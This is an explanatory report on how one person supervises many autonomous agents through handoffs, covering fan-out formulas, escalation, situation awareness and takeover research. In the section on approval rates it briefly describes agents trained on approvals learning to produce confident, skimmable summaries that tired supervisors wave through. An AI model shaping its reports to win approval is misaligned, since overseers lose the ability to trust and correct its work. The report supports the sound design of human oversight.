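# Human supervision of many autonomous agents through handoffs

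## What supervision by handoff is and what makes it good

Supervision by handoff divides work between one person and several autonomous machines, such as drones, driverless cars, warehouse robots or AI programs that write software. Each machine carries out its task alone for minutes or hours. The person is responsible for all of them but acts only occasionally, when one stops, requests input, sets off an alarm or delivers finished work. Power stations, refineries and aircraft cockpits have worked in similar ways for decades, and much of what we know about the weaknesses of this arrangement comes from them.

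The person is the *supervisor*. Each self-running machine or program is an *agent*, and all the agents that one supervisor or one team covers make up a *fleet*. A *handoff* is the moment at which a decision, a task or control passes from an agent to a person. If the agent itself starts the handoff, or an automatic check on the agent does, the handoff is an *escalation*, and the rule that decides which situations go to a person is the *escalation policy*. (Some writers use "handoff" for something much larger, the lasting transfer of a whole area of work from people to AI. That is a different subject.)

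### Five handoffs in one morning

Suppose a developer starts five coding agents at nine o'clock and turns to her own work. The first soon asks which of two date formats in a customer's file is right. The second asks permission to run a command that will delete a database table. The third sends nothing, but a spending check flags it for calling a paid service 4,000 times in ten minutes. The fourth has moved half of a data set to a new server and can neither finish nor undo the move, so she has to complete it by hand. The fifth finishes and submits 600 changed lines for review. By eleven she has dealt with all five and has seen almost nothing of what they did in between. A remote assistant who answers questions from driverless cars does similar work but has much less time to respond.

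These five handoffs ask for different things, and silence from the supervisor has a different result in each case.

| Handoff | What the supervisor has to supply | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A fact or a preference that the agent lacks | The agent waits, or guesses |
| Request for permission | A judgement on one action before it happens | The action happens or not, depending on the default |
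| Alarm | A diagnosis, often from very little | The fault continues |
| Demand to take control | The work itself, from wherever the agent left it | The agent needs a *safe fallback*, such as pausing or pulling over |
| Finished work | A verdict on many decisions at once | The work sits in a queue |

A developer who gets a question about a date format already knows what the problem is, but one who gets 600 changed lines to review has to find out whether there is a problem at all. So the number of handoffs per hour is a poor measure of a supervisor's load unless the handoffs are also broken down by type.

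### Approving every step, watching, or waiting for the call

The developer could have worked differently. She could have approved every command, or she could have kept all five agents on screen and watched.

Approving every step may be the safest choice for a single slow agent, but it slows a fleet to the pace of one reader, and the checking is itself work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants, mentions an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help than without it. They still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a further problem with AI agents, approval fatigue, in which people who approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they approve.

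A more basic problem with continuous watching is that people cannot sustain it. Bainbridge, citing laboratory work on vigilance from 1950, says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Also, if the computer has the job because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, then no person can check in real time that it is doing so correctly. The watcher can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

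She concluded that an automatic alarm has to spot rare abnormalities, which is the basic idea of supervision by handoff. She also asked who would notice when the alarm was not working. Handoffs free the supervisor from constantly watching screens, but supervision then depends on the escalation policy and on a person who has not been following the case before it is handed over.

This exchange still has the older problem. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) treat deciding whether to intervene, watching for a critical event, and accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as roles that all keep a person away from direct control. They think people are ill-suited to all three.

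Real arrangements mix the modes. The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues collect include *action gating*, where the agent must get explicit verification before it takes a consequential path, and *batch review*, where it completes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together. A developer can, for example, gate deletions and review everything else in batches.

### Supervisory control

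The research literature calls this job *supervisory control*. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the name to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. How closely the manager has to be involved depends on how intelligent the staff are. In the strict sense, supervisory control means that a person sets the starting conditions, adjusts them from time to time and receives information, while a computer steers from moment to moment through its own sensors and motors. One person can supervise many low-level systems in this way. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

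They describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps:

1. planning
2. instructing the computer
3. monitoring it and making small adjustments
4. intervening when necessary
5. learning from what happened, so as to plan better

The steps run at different speeds. Adjustments follow monitoring almost at once, an intervention leads to new instructions after a while, and lessons reach the next plan only after a long delay. Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists six steps, with diagnosis as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. This separation is useful for handoffs because the developer whose agent has stuck halfway through a data transfer cannot intervene sensibly until she has worked out what state the data are in, and that may take longer than the repair. The cycle also makes clear that handoffs begin before the agent stops, since she would never have received the first question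 if her nine o'clock instructions had named the date format.

According to the 1984 account, a supervisor cannot be aware of everything going on in the system, and might not be able to weigh it all even with full access. A good system should therefore supply only what the decision at hand needs, in a form the person can understand. It should also flag conditions that may need attention and suggest courses of action, or at least show where the alternatives lead. How trustworthy the system seems to the supervisor also matters, whether or not that perception is accurate. Sheridan and Hennessy expect an operator who distrusts the system to spend time checking its low-level functions and, past some point, to prefer doing the job alone. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

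The division of labour in a framework from the age of control rooms carries over well to AI agents, but the assumption that the subordinate is predictable does not. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, separates systems that execute a policy written beforehand from agents that generate a course of action while running. Engineers can inspect a prewritten policy before anyone switches the machine on, but they cannot inspect a course of action that the agent has yet to generate. Such an agent also acts between a person's checks, so it may have made the choices behind a problem long before someone notices it. In Foster's scheme, oversight then becomes less about issuing commands and more about deciding where scarce human attention should go.

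In 1984, the workshop behind the report held that people were far better than any computer-based optimal controller in non-routine circumstances, partly because nobody could write down the criteria and equations for such cases. That premise may no longer hold, because today's agents do not need the equations. Measurement is now needed to tell whether the person receiving a handoff is better than the agent in a particular kind of case.

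### Situation awareness and being out of the loop

A supervisor who picks up a handoff needs *situation awareness*. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. In the stuck data transfer, the developer reaches the first level when she sees that the job has stopped and which tables have moved. She reaches the second when she realises that the orders table now exists on both servers and that customers are still writing to the old one. She reaches the third when she knows that the two copies will disagree within the hour. A dashboard of red and green lights can give her the first level without the other two.

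People who have stopped following an automated process tend to lose all three. They are then *out of the loop*, and step in slowly or poorly. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to a combination of attention lapses during long monitoring, too much trust in reliable automation, a fading understanding of the current state, and a decline in manual skill. The harm appears mostly when something fails. Operators notice the failure later, may not know how to correct it, and may have lost the skill to do so.

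In two of their aviation cases, the crew did not learn of a problem in time because automation hid it or failed to warn them. In the 1980s, a Boeing 747 over the Pacific gradually lost power in an engine, and the autopilot compensated so well that the pilot did not notice the problem as it grew. Once the autopilot was no longer controlling the aircraft, the 747 stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-80 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set. The crew had not checked the settings by hand and relied on an automatic warning, which failed. The aircraft crashed, and one person on board survived.

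Kaber and Endsley had thirty university students play a simulation in which they had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes drifted to the centre of the screen. The experiment compared ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The levels differed in whether the person, the computer or both monitored the screen, devised options, chose among them and carried out the choice. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation cut out three times, leaving the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen at random times and asked the student what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

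*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports that automating the execution of actions helps in normal running but harms recovery once the automation fails. In the study, thirty students played a game in which they had to deal with boxes. They dealt with the most boxes when they handled the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry out actions. They let the most boxes slip through when they played fully manually.

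A ten-minute game played by thirty people is weak evidence about supervising a fleet, or about skills that fade over months. But the direction of the result has wider support. Slides from the National Academies present a 2013 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and Li, which found that when automation is working well, situation awareness drops as the degree of automation rises.

### Bainbridge's ironies

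Bainbridge argued that the cases that reach people are hard, which makes being out of the loop a bigger problem. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. They leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, often with little support for doing them.

Operators lose the practice that would prepare them for those tasks at the same time. An experienced process operator moves the output smoothly to a new value with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Skills like this deteriorate without use, so a former expert who has spent a year monitoring may now be a beginner. That person takes over when something is wrong, which is when an operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

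Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people retrieve best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. In 1983 Bainbridge already worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need a picture of the current state. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who answers an alarm has no such preparation, and has to act on minimal information or take time to think. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

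Endsley thinks the original warnings still hold for AI agents, and *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) adds five ironies specific to AI, among them that people have trouble understanding these systems and seeing their limits. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents also erodes the abilities that supervision requires. They reject the objection that people will adapt as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. The distinction is fair, but some of their evidence comes from developers' self-reports and from studies of people using AI for other things, such as writing essays. The claim that supervising agents erodes these abilities therefore still depends heavily on analogy.

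The analogy also fits some agents better than others. Bainbridge noted that a machine can shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap, and that the hard cases are processes that someone must stabilise while they run, like an aircraft in the air. Most coding agents can pause with little disruption, so the time pressure in her argument applies to them only weakly. A car in moving traffic is much more like the aircraft. Her point about supervisors losing skill and background knowledge applies to both coding agents and cars.

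### Four questions

Whether such an arrangement works comes down to four questions about the cases that needed a person.

1. Was the right case sent?
2. Did a person reach it in time?
3. Did that person understand it?
4. Did the answer improve the outcome?

The Detroit case failed on the first question because the warning never sounded. A *missed escalation* is a case that needed a person and did not reach one, while an *unnecessary escalation* is one that reached a person although the agent could have handled it safely alone. The second question compares how long people take with how long they have. The third is about situation awareness, which a supervisor can lack even when answering promptly and confidently. The fourth, which is easy to forget, is whether the person's response leads to a better result than the agent would have produced had nobody answered. Bainbridge's rusty operator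 may get the alarm, arrive in time, diagnose the fault correctly and still set the plant oscillating.

Each question applies only to the cases that passed the one before. Let *s* be the share of cases needing a person that the system sends to one, *t* the share of those that someone reaches in time, *u* the share of those that the person understands, and *a* the share of those in which the answer helps. The share of cases needing a person that end well through supervision is then *s* × *t* × *u* × *a*. Even if every share is 90 percent, the product is about 66 percent, so about a third of the cases that needed help did not get it.

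The four numbers also cannot be improved separately. A more cautious escalation policy raises *s*, but it also sends the supervisor more unnecessary cases, which take up the time and attention that *t* and *u* depend on. Adding agents takes up the same time and attention, so fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise effectively, depends on the escalation policy.

The approval rate is the easiest number to collect, but it isn't enough to answer any of the four questions. A high rate is equally consistent with excellent agents and with a supervisor who has stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, because a tired supervisor approves them quickly.

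## How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers in the early 2000s studied how many agents one person can supervise, a number called *fan-out*, and found that it depends on the ratio between two quantities. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long an agent can be left alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the person needs to bring it back up.

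### The basic formula

Suppose a coding agent works usefully for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the developer's time. While it runs, she can serve five other agents at 4 minutes each before the first one needs her again, so she can supervise six. In general, she can fit NT / IT other agents into one neglect period, and the agent she started with makes one more:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1 = (NT + IT) / IT

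In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive the same result from the share of a person's attention that each robot takes up. That share is IT / (IT + NT), or one-sixth in the example, and fan-out is one divided by it. An ordinary car has almost no neglect time, so it takes up nearly all of the driver's attention and the fan-out is one.

The formula is less objective than it looks, because somebody has to choose the acceptable level of performance. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) had forty students guide simulated robots through mazes, and used arithmetic problems or a second robot to draw their attention away from the first robot for set periods. After 30 seconds without attention, robots that followed a list of waypoints were still working at about 40 percent of their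 capacity. Robots that the students steered by joystick, or told only what to do at the next junction, had dropped to zero or close to it. A supervisor who requires 60 percent would therefore get a shorter neglect time from the waypoint robot than one who accepts 30 percent, and so could supervise fewer robots.

Neglect time also depends on the person supervising. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured it without a user, by putting a robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing how long it kept making progress. This consistently overestimated neglect time. Videotapes showed that users saw a dead end coming and stepped in early, or did not trust the robot with small problems and sent it on short errands. Olsen and Wood then timed from a user's command until the user gave another command or the robot stopped making progress. Likewise, if a developer checks every fifteen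 minutes on coding agents that could run for two hours, her fan-out is the same as if they could run for only fifteen minutes.

One ratio is not enough when the agents differ. In that case, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to attend to all the others. Suppose four of the developer's agents need 4 minutes of attention each and the fifth can run alone for only 10 minutes. The fleet fails the test because attending to the other four takes 16 minutes. She would have to visit the fifth agent twice per round or give it to someone else.

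### Adding the time agents spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that the person turns to each agent the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a paper on drones, drop this assumption and add wait time (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Wait time has two parts. Queue time is how long a drone waits because the person is busy with another. Wait time due to loss of situation awareness is how long a drone needs help before the person notices. Interaction time already includes the minutes the person spends getting back into a problem after turning to it.

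In the coding example, if each agent sits idle for 2 minutes before the developer notices, fan-out falls from 6 to about 4.3 (20 / (4 + 2) + 1). If she notices at once but needs 2 extra minutes per handoff to remember what the agent was doing, interaction time rises to 6 minutes and fan-out is again about 4.3. In both cases, adding 2 minutes to each 20-minute run reduces the number of agents she can supervise by more than a quarter.

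The two cases give the same number, but only rereading takes up the developer's time. An agent waiting unnoticed takes none, so on a strict count of her minutes she could add more agents, though all of them would be idle for part of the day. Cummings and Mitchell put waiting in the denominator because the drone should have been getting attention during that time, so the correction is a penalty for poor service. They offer the result as an upper limit and warn against reading it as a forecast. The formula is also slightly circular, because the length of the queue depends on the number of agents, which the formula is meant to calculate.

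In their experiment, twelve people, most of them with some piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a strike mission. The drones flew themselves along planned routes, and the person replanned when targets or threats changed. Each person did a calm session with seven such changes and a busy one with thirteen. Including the measured waits lowered predicted capacity in the busy session by 36 to 67 percent, depending on what help the software gave.

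Problems that nobody had noticed caused most of the waiting, 63 percent in the calm session and 72 percent in the busy one. People forgot to fire on a target and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area.

More automation had limited benefits. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired automatically unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds, yet unnoticed problems still cut predicted capacity by 36 percent. In a fuller report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) add that this version did best on several measures but also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to spread the work. Its users spent quiet moments trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones that needed them.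 Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain, but the finding that unnoticed problems dominate does not depend on it.

An alarm removes most of the time an agent spends waiting for its supervisor to notice a problem. A coding agent that stops and messages the developer will not go unnoticed for long, provided she reads her messages. An agent that goes wrong and carries on is a missed escalation, and the whole period until somebody finds out counts as wait time. A supervisor can therefore cover more agents if they reliably call for help than if she has to discover problems herself.

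### What people managed in experiments

Published estimates vary widely, mostly because "supervise" can mean very different work. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier estimates of four or five vehicles for a person who manages missions while automation handles flying and navigation, and up to twelve for looser supervisory control. The figure of twelve comes from Cummings and Guerlain's 2007 work on supervising fleets of 8 to 16 missiles.

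Porat and colleagues studied experienced military drone operators, and their first study shows how much the display matters. Five operators monitored the technical health of a fleet. With a paper checklist and one drone on screen at a time, monitoring five drones exhausted them within an hour. Checking a single drone took 5 minutes, and finding the source of a fault took 13. When the display showed all the drones together and the software flagged abnormal values, operators spotted most faults within about 5 seconds. After the researchers grouped the indicators further, operators could watch about 15 drones, but they reported feeling that they were losing control when the seventeenth was added.

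The researchers then added graphs that helped operators find out why something was wrong. Diagnosis got much faster, taking less than 5 minutes in 95 percent of cases. But the number of drones the operators could cover dropped to 10, because they were spending their attention on diagnosis and could not get to every fault. The smaller fleet got better supervision, but the ratio of agents to people does not measure that improvement.

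Operators could supervise far fewer drones when they also had to direct the cameras. Ten operators tracked a moving vehicle better with two linked drones than with one, but seven of the ten gave up before the end when they had to guard a building, follow a suspect vehicle and scan a shoreline with three drones. Better tools later let one person manage three drones, but some operators given four ignored the fourth.

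*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tested fleet size more directly. Twelve people used teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze within eight minutes, and lost any robot still inside when time ran out. The number of objects collected rose until there were six robots and then levelled off, but people lost more robots with teams of six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object. Measuring output alone would miss the extra losses with six robots.

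The study also tested whether measurements from one team size could predict the best size, and the predictions were poor. The basic formula gave a higher fan-out when the person had more robots during the measurement. People with only two robots used their spare time to make small changes to the robots' routes, which shortened the neglect time, while people with eight left the robots alone. The formula gave answers in the right range only when the measurements came from teams of six or eight. The version with wait times was more consistent, but its answers were too low. None of the four methods that Crandall and Cummings compared consistently predicted the observed range.

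Some overloaded supervisors in Crandall and Cummings's (2008) experiment left vehicles idle, but many did not. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* reports that people with eight vehicles sent more than six into a maze in the first minute on average, although they could not manage more than six effectively. Near the end they again sent in too many, realised the mistake in the last minute and rushed to get them out, often too late. It therefore seems unwise to let supervisors decide by feel how many agents to run.

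### Why real capacity is below the formula

Even the corrected formula treats the agents as independent, which they often aren't. When two coding agents edit the same files, one's change can break the other's work, so a supervisor can't neglect either for as long as if it were working alone. Dependence can also help. Crandall and colleagues used measurements from single robots to predict how quickly 24 people would finish a search task with three robots each. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex ones, people with the simpler controls finished much faster than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so these people parked the robots in different regions and waited for a goal to appear near one of them. Dependence between AI agents is probably less helpful in most cases.

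Requests also bunch together. The formula's six agents would fill every minute of the developer's day, but only if their requests never overlapped. If each agent needs her one-sixth of the time, independently of the others, then for about a third of the time none of them needs her, and for about a quarter of the time at least two need her at once. Real requests bunch more than this, since agents that start together tend to finish together, and one failed server can stop all of them.

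Switching between robots also takes time. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: looking over the fleet and choosing which robot to help, recalling its goals and problems, working out what to do, and giving the command. They expected the first two to take longer as the fleet grew. In the maze experiment, Crandall and Cummings found that interaction time hardly changed with team size, which counts against this. But people with more robots less often picked the one that most needed help.

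Letting software make the choice does not solve the problem. When software picked the next vehicle in the 2008 experiment, people spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each interaction, apparently because they had not chosen the vehicle and needed time to understand its situation. Their scores were no better. That delay matters in an eight-minute game but would not matter to a developer. However, it can take a developer minutes to do the equivalent, which is to open a session she had forgotten about and read back through it.

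Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, compared monitoring one agent at a time with monitoring two together. At Tsinghua University, twelve students worked with two kinds of simulated assistant, one that recommended unmanned vehicles for a task and one that kept a ship on course. When monitoring two agents together, the students rated their workload about a fifth higher and their situation awareness a third lower. They rated their awareness lower still if the two agents were of different kinds. The total number of tasks was the same either way, so the difference came from doing them in parallel. The paper does not report whether the students also made more mistakes.

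In a second experiment with 22 students, the agents showed more of their reasoning. The vehicle assistant displayed the calculation behind its recommendation, and the ship's system helped diagnose abnormal values instead of only pointing them out. Accuracy rose from about 75 to 82 percent, and workload fell. This suggests that better explanations can restore some of a supervisor's capacity, although the experiment involved only two agents, far fewer than a fleet.

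Unnecessary escalations also reduce the number of agents one person can supervise. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the standard model ignores false alarms. If each of the developer's agents asks her two questions per run that it could have settled itself, and each question takes her a minute, she spends 6 minutes per run instead of 4, and her fan-out falls back to 4.3.

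Finally, people's performance drops before they run out of time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse. Six agents that each need one-sixth of the developer's time would keep her fully busy. At 70 percent, she could supervise about four, or about three if each handoff also takes 2 minutes of rereading. The 70 percent figure comes from control tasks and may not apply to reviewing code, but half the theoretical fan-out seems a more sensible starting point than the full number.

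### Several people sharing one fleet

If one person cannot supervise all the robots, the obvious step is to add another person. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs in a simulated bomb-disposal exercise. Some had six bomb-sniffing robots, and others also had eight minesweeping robots. Each person in a pair actively controlled over 35 percent fewer robots than a person working alone. In the harder version, pairs felt less pressed for time, and each member answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander.

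However, the pairs did not get much more of the main job done, finding an average of 30.5 mines per pair, compared with 28 for one person alone. Whetten and colleagues attribute this to the task. Most of the mines lay near the doors of buildings, so the easy ones were found quickly and the rest were scattered, and the bomb search had only five buildings to send robots into. That explanation is plausible, but it means we cannot learn from this experiment how much a second supervisor adds when there is plenty of work. Pairs found more mines when one person took on most of the mine-sweeping robots (the correlation was 0.89), which is some evidence for dividing a mixed fleet by type of work.

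They then used a simulation to test whether leaving the operator spare time improves performance. Total performance peaked when the operator had about half of their capacity free, because they could attend to robots before performance dropped to the minimum. Two operators with five robots each also did better than one fully loaded operator with ten, even after a 20 percent deduction for communication. The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, mainly that a robot's performance rises steadily while someone attends to it and falls steadily afterwards. The basic formula lets each agent's performance fall to the lowest acceptable level before anyone helps it, so it isn't surprising that agents perform better when their supervisor is less busy.

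Sharing control among operators has its own drawbacks. When Porat and colleagues had three operators share three drones, the team missed 1 percent of the vehicles entering or leaving a building, while one operator with special tools missed 3 percent. But the team reported the same vehicle twice in 25 percent of cases, against 8 percent for the single operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission instead of 3.5. Four operators with four drones talked constantly and filed many duplicate reports. One operator tended to do better when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, and a team tended to do better otherwise.

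With AI agents, the equivalent of the duplicate reports is two people answering the same question, perhaps differently. A shared queue should at least show who has taken each handoff. Keeping each person with the same agents probably also helps, since whoever answered an agent's last question has less to reread.

### When AI agents take on longer tasks

None of these experiments used AI agents that write software or reports, and such agents are changing quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, which has been growing fast. This measure is not the same as neglect time, so putting its growth straight into the formula doesn't show that one person will soon supervise hundreds of agents.

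Using METR's time horizon to estimate neglect time has two problems. METR measures a task by how long a skilled person would need for it, which may be far longer than the agent runs. Also, most supervisors would not leave alone an agent that succeeds only half the time, so the neglect time at an acceptable level of quality is shorter than METR's 50% time horizon.

The larger problem is interaction time, because longer runs produce more work to check. Olsen and Goodrich saw early on that neglect time and interaction effort are not independent. In their example, a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic might run by itself for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the person ends up worse off. Similarly, a developer who hands over a day-long task must write a longer brief and read a longer result.

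The table shows fan-out under three assumptions about review. All three start with an agent that works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. The 2 minutes are the fixed time the supervisor takes to get back into the task.

| Agent runs alone for | Review always takes 4 minutes | Review takes 2 minutes plus 10% of the run | Review takes 2 minutes plus 10%, 20%, then 30% of the run |
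|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 hours | 31 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| 8 hours | 121 | 10.6 | 4.3 |

The second column is optimistic because it assumes the developer can check eight hours of work as quickly as twenty minutes. In the third column, review time grows in proportion to the length of the run, so fan-out can never go above 11 however long the agents work. In the last column, each minute of work takes longer to check as runs get longer, because later choices build on earlier ones, and fan-out falls as the agents improve. The percentages are invented and matter less than which column fits a particular kind of work. A supervisor can find that out by timing her reviews. Work with a reliable automatic test may be near the second column, while a long report full of judgement calls is more likely to be near the last.

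Slowing an agent down can raise fan-out without getting more work done. Suppose an agent needs 30 minutes for a job and the developer needs an hour to review it. The formula gives a fan-out of 1.5. If a slower agent takes eight hours over the same job, the fan-out is 9. She still finishes one job per hour in both cases, because her reviewing limits the rate. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a similar problem with robots, since making a robot drive more slowly raises its neglect time. Fan-out is therefore a useful check on whether a supervisor has too many agents, but a bad target. A better measure of progress is how much sound work gets through per hour of her attention. She can raise that only by spending less time on each piece of work or by having fewer pieces that need her.

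To find her limit, the developer can log how long each agent runs before it needs her, how long it then waits, and how long she spends on it, including rereading. She should measure with a fleet close to the size she plans to run, since people with two agents tend to meddle. The formula then gives an upper limit. She can start at about half that number and add one agent at a time, tracking both the amount of accepted work and the number of faults that turn up later. Olsen and Wood describe adding robots until performance stops rising, and warn that this takes many trials. She should also track faults because losses in the maze experiment started to climb while the output still looked fine.

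## How long people need to take over, and how well they do it

The fan-out formula treats the time a supervisor spends on a handoff as one number. Research on takeovers examines what happens during that time. Most of it concerns cars that drive themselves on a motorway and sometimes issue a request for the person in the driver's seat to take the wheel. *Takeover time* runs from that request until the person acts. The *time budget* runs from the request until it is too late to act, for example because the car has reached a crashed vehicle in its lane.

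Giving a driver more warning is difficult because the car must detect the problem from farther away. At 120 km/h a car travels 33 metres every second, so to give seven seconds' warning it must detect the problem from more than 230 metres away. Engineers therefore want to know the shortest warning that works.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is playing a game on a tablet when the car sounds a tone. She has to notice the tone, look up, understand what is happening on the road, decide whether to brake or change lanes, act, and return to steady driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar sequence and adds the step of moving hands and feet back to the controls. In practice the steps overlap. Her hands can reach the wheel while her eyes are still searching the road, and she can brake before she understands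 the situation.

The measured takeover time depends on when researchers stop timing. Some stop when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) prefer the deliberate input in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles. One of their reasons is that the time people take to get physically ready hardly changes between situations, perhaps because it is mostly reflex. A measure that varies so little cannot show whether the driver is ready for a particular situation.

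The first deliberate input is a better measure, but it still comes early in the process.

### Faster takeovers can be worse

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a driving simulator and told them the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it signaled for help. After about 15 minutes, while the driver was busy with a visual task on a screen, the car sounded a tone and showed an icon. At the same moment, the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed an accident blocking the lane. Half the drivers had five seconds before they would hit it, and half had seven. A separate group drove the same road manually.

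Drivers with five seconds' warning reacted sooner, braking after 2.1 seconds and steering after 2.3 on average, compared with 3.1 and 3.7 seconds for those with the longer warning. But they braked more, checked their mirrors and blind spots less, and in three cases made an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. The researchers had left the middle lane empty, and they think the risk of a collision would have been high if a car had been in the blind spot.

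Drivers given seven seconds did not drive normally either. Their peak acceleration, a measure of how hard they braked or swerved, averaged 0.58 g, compared with 0.18 g for people who had been driving by hand all along. The difference in acceleration between the five-second and seven-second groups was not statistically significant, so the evidence against five seconds is mainly the missed checks and panicky manoeuvres. Seven seconds has since become a common time budget in takeover research, even though the seven-second group was small, with only 13 drivers left after the researchers excluded those who spotted the accident early.

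The result also means a short takeover time is not evidence of a good takeover, because people use the time they have. Across the studies Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when the time budget was larger. A manager who rewards supervisors for answering quickly will probably get quick answers, but will have to measure their quality separately.

Measuring quality is harder because researchers do not agree on how to do it. Cao, Zhou and colleagues point out that the lack of standard measures makes it difficult to combine findings, and Liang and colleagues count 38 indicators of how a takeover went. These indicators can conflict. For example, a driver who brakes violently may score well on distance from the obstacle but frighten everyone in the car.

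### How long it takes to understand the scene

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured understanding separately from driving. They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway seen from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars. After each clip, the viewer placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was going faster than the viewer's own car, slower, or at the same speed.

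Viewers could tell which lanes the cars were in after about 3 seconds and how many cars there were after about 7. Their estimates of the cars' positions improved until about 12 seconds, and their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the length of the longest clip. This order makes sense because a viewer has to find a car before tracking it. But drivers need relative speed, the slowest of these to judge, to predict whether a gap in the next lane will still be there in a moment.

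Viewers also rated whether they had enough time and how difficult the task was. People who felt short of time or found the task hard did not reliably do worse. With about thirty people, the experiment could have missed a modest relationship between these ratings and performance, but its results don't support relying on supervisors to say when they are ready. People who drove more often placed the cars more accurately.

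It's unclear whether a real driver would need more or less time than the viewers in this laboratory memory test. The test counted every car equally, although a real driver can ignore many of them. But the viewers had no tablet to put down and no car to control, and they gave the clip their full attention from the start.

A simulator experiment on hazard detection points to a similar range. *Minimum time to situation awareness* (Samuel and colleagues, 2016) compared people who drove throughout with people who got control back 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard appeared. Those who drove throughout detected nearly 40 percent more hazards than those given 4 seconds. According to Lu and colleagues' summary of the study, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to do as well as those who drove throughout.

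### How long control stays unsettled

A takeover continues after the person has acted and understood the situation. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed data from 37 drivers in a motorway simulator at the University of Leeds. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes, and in another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds.

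Drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control properly. They made few steering corrections at first, then many in quick succession, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.2 kilometres in 40 seconds. The drivers had no advance warning, which may explain part of the delay, so these figures apply better to abrupt handoffs than to announced ones.

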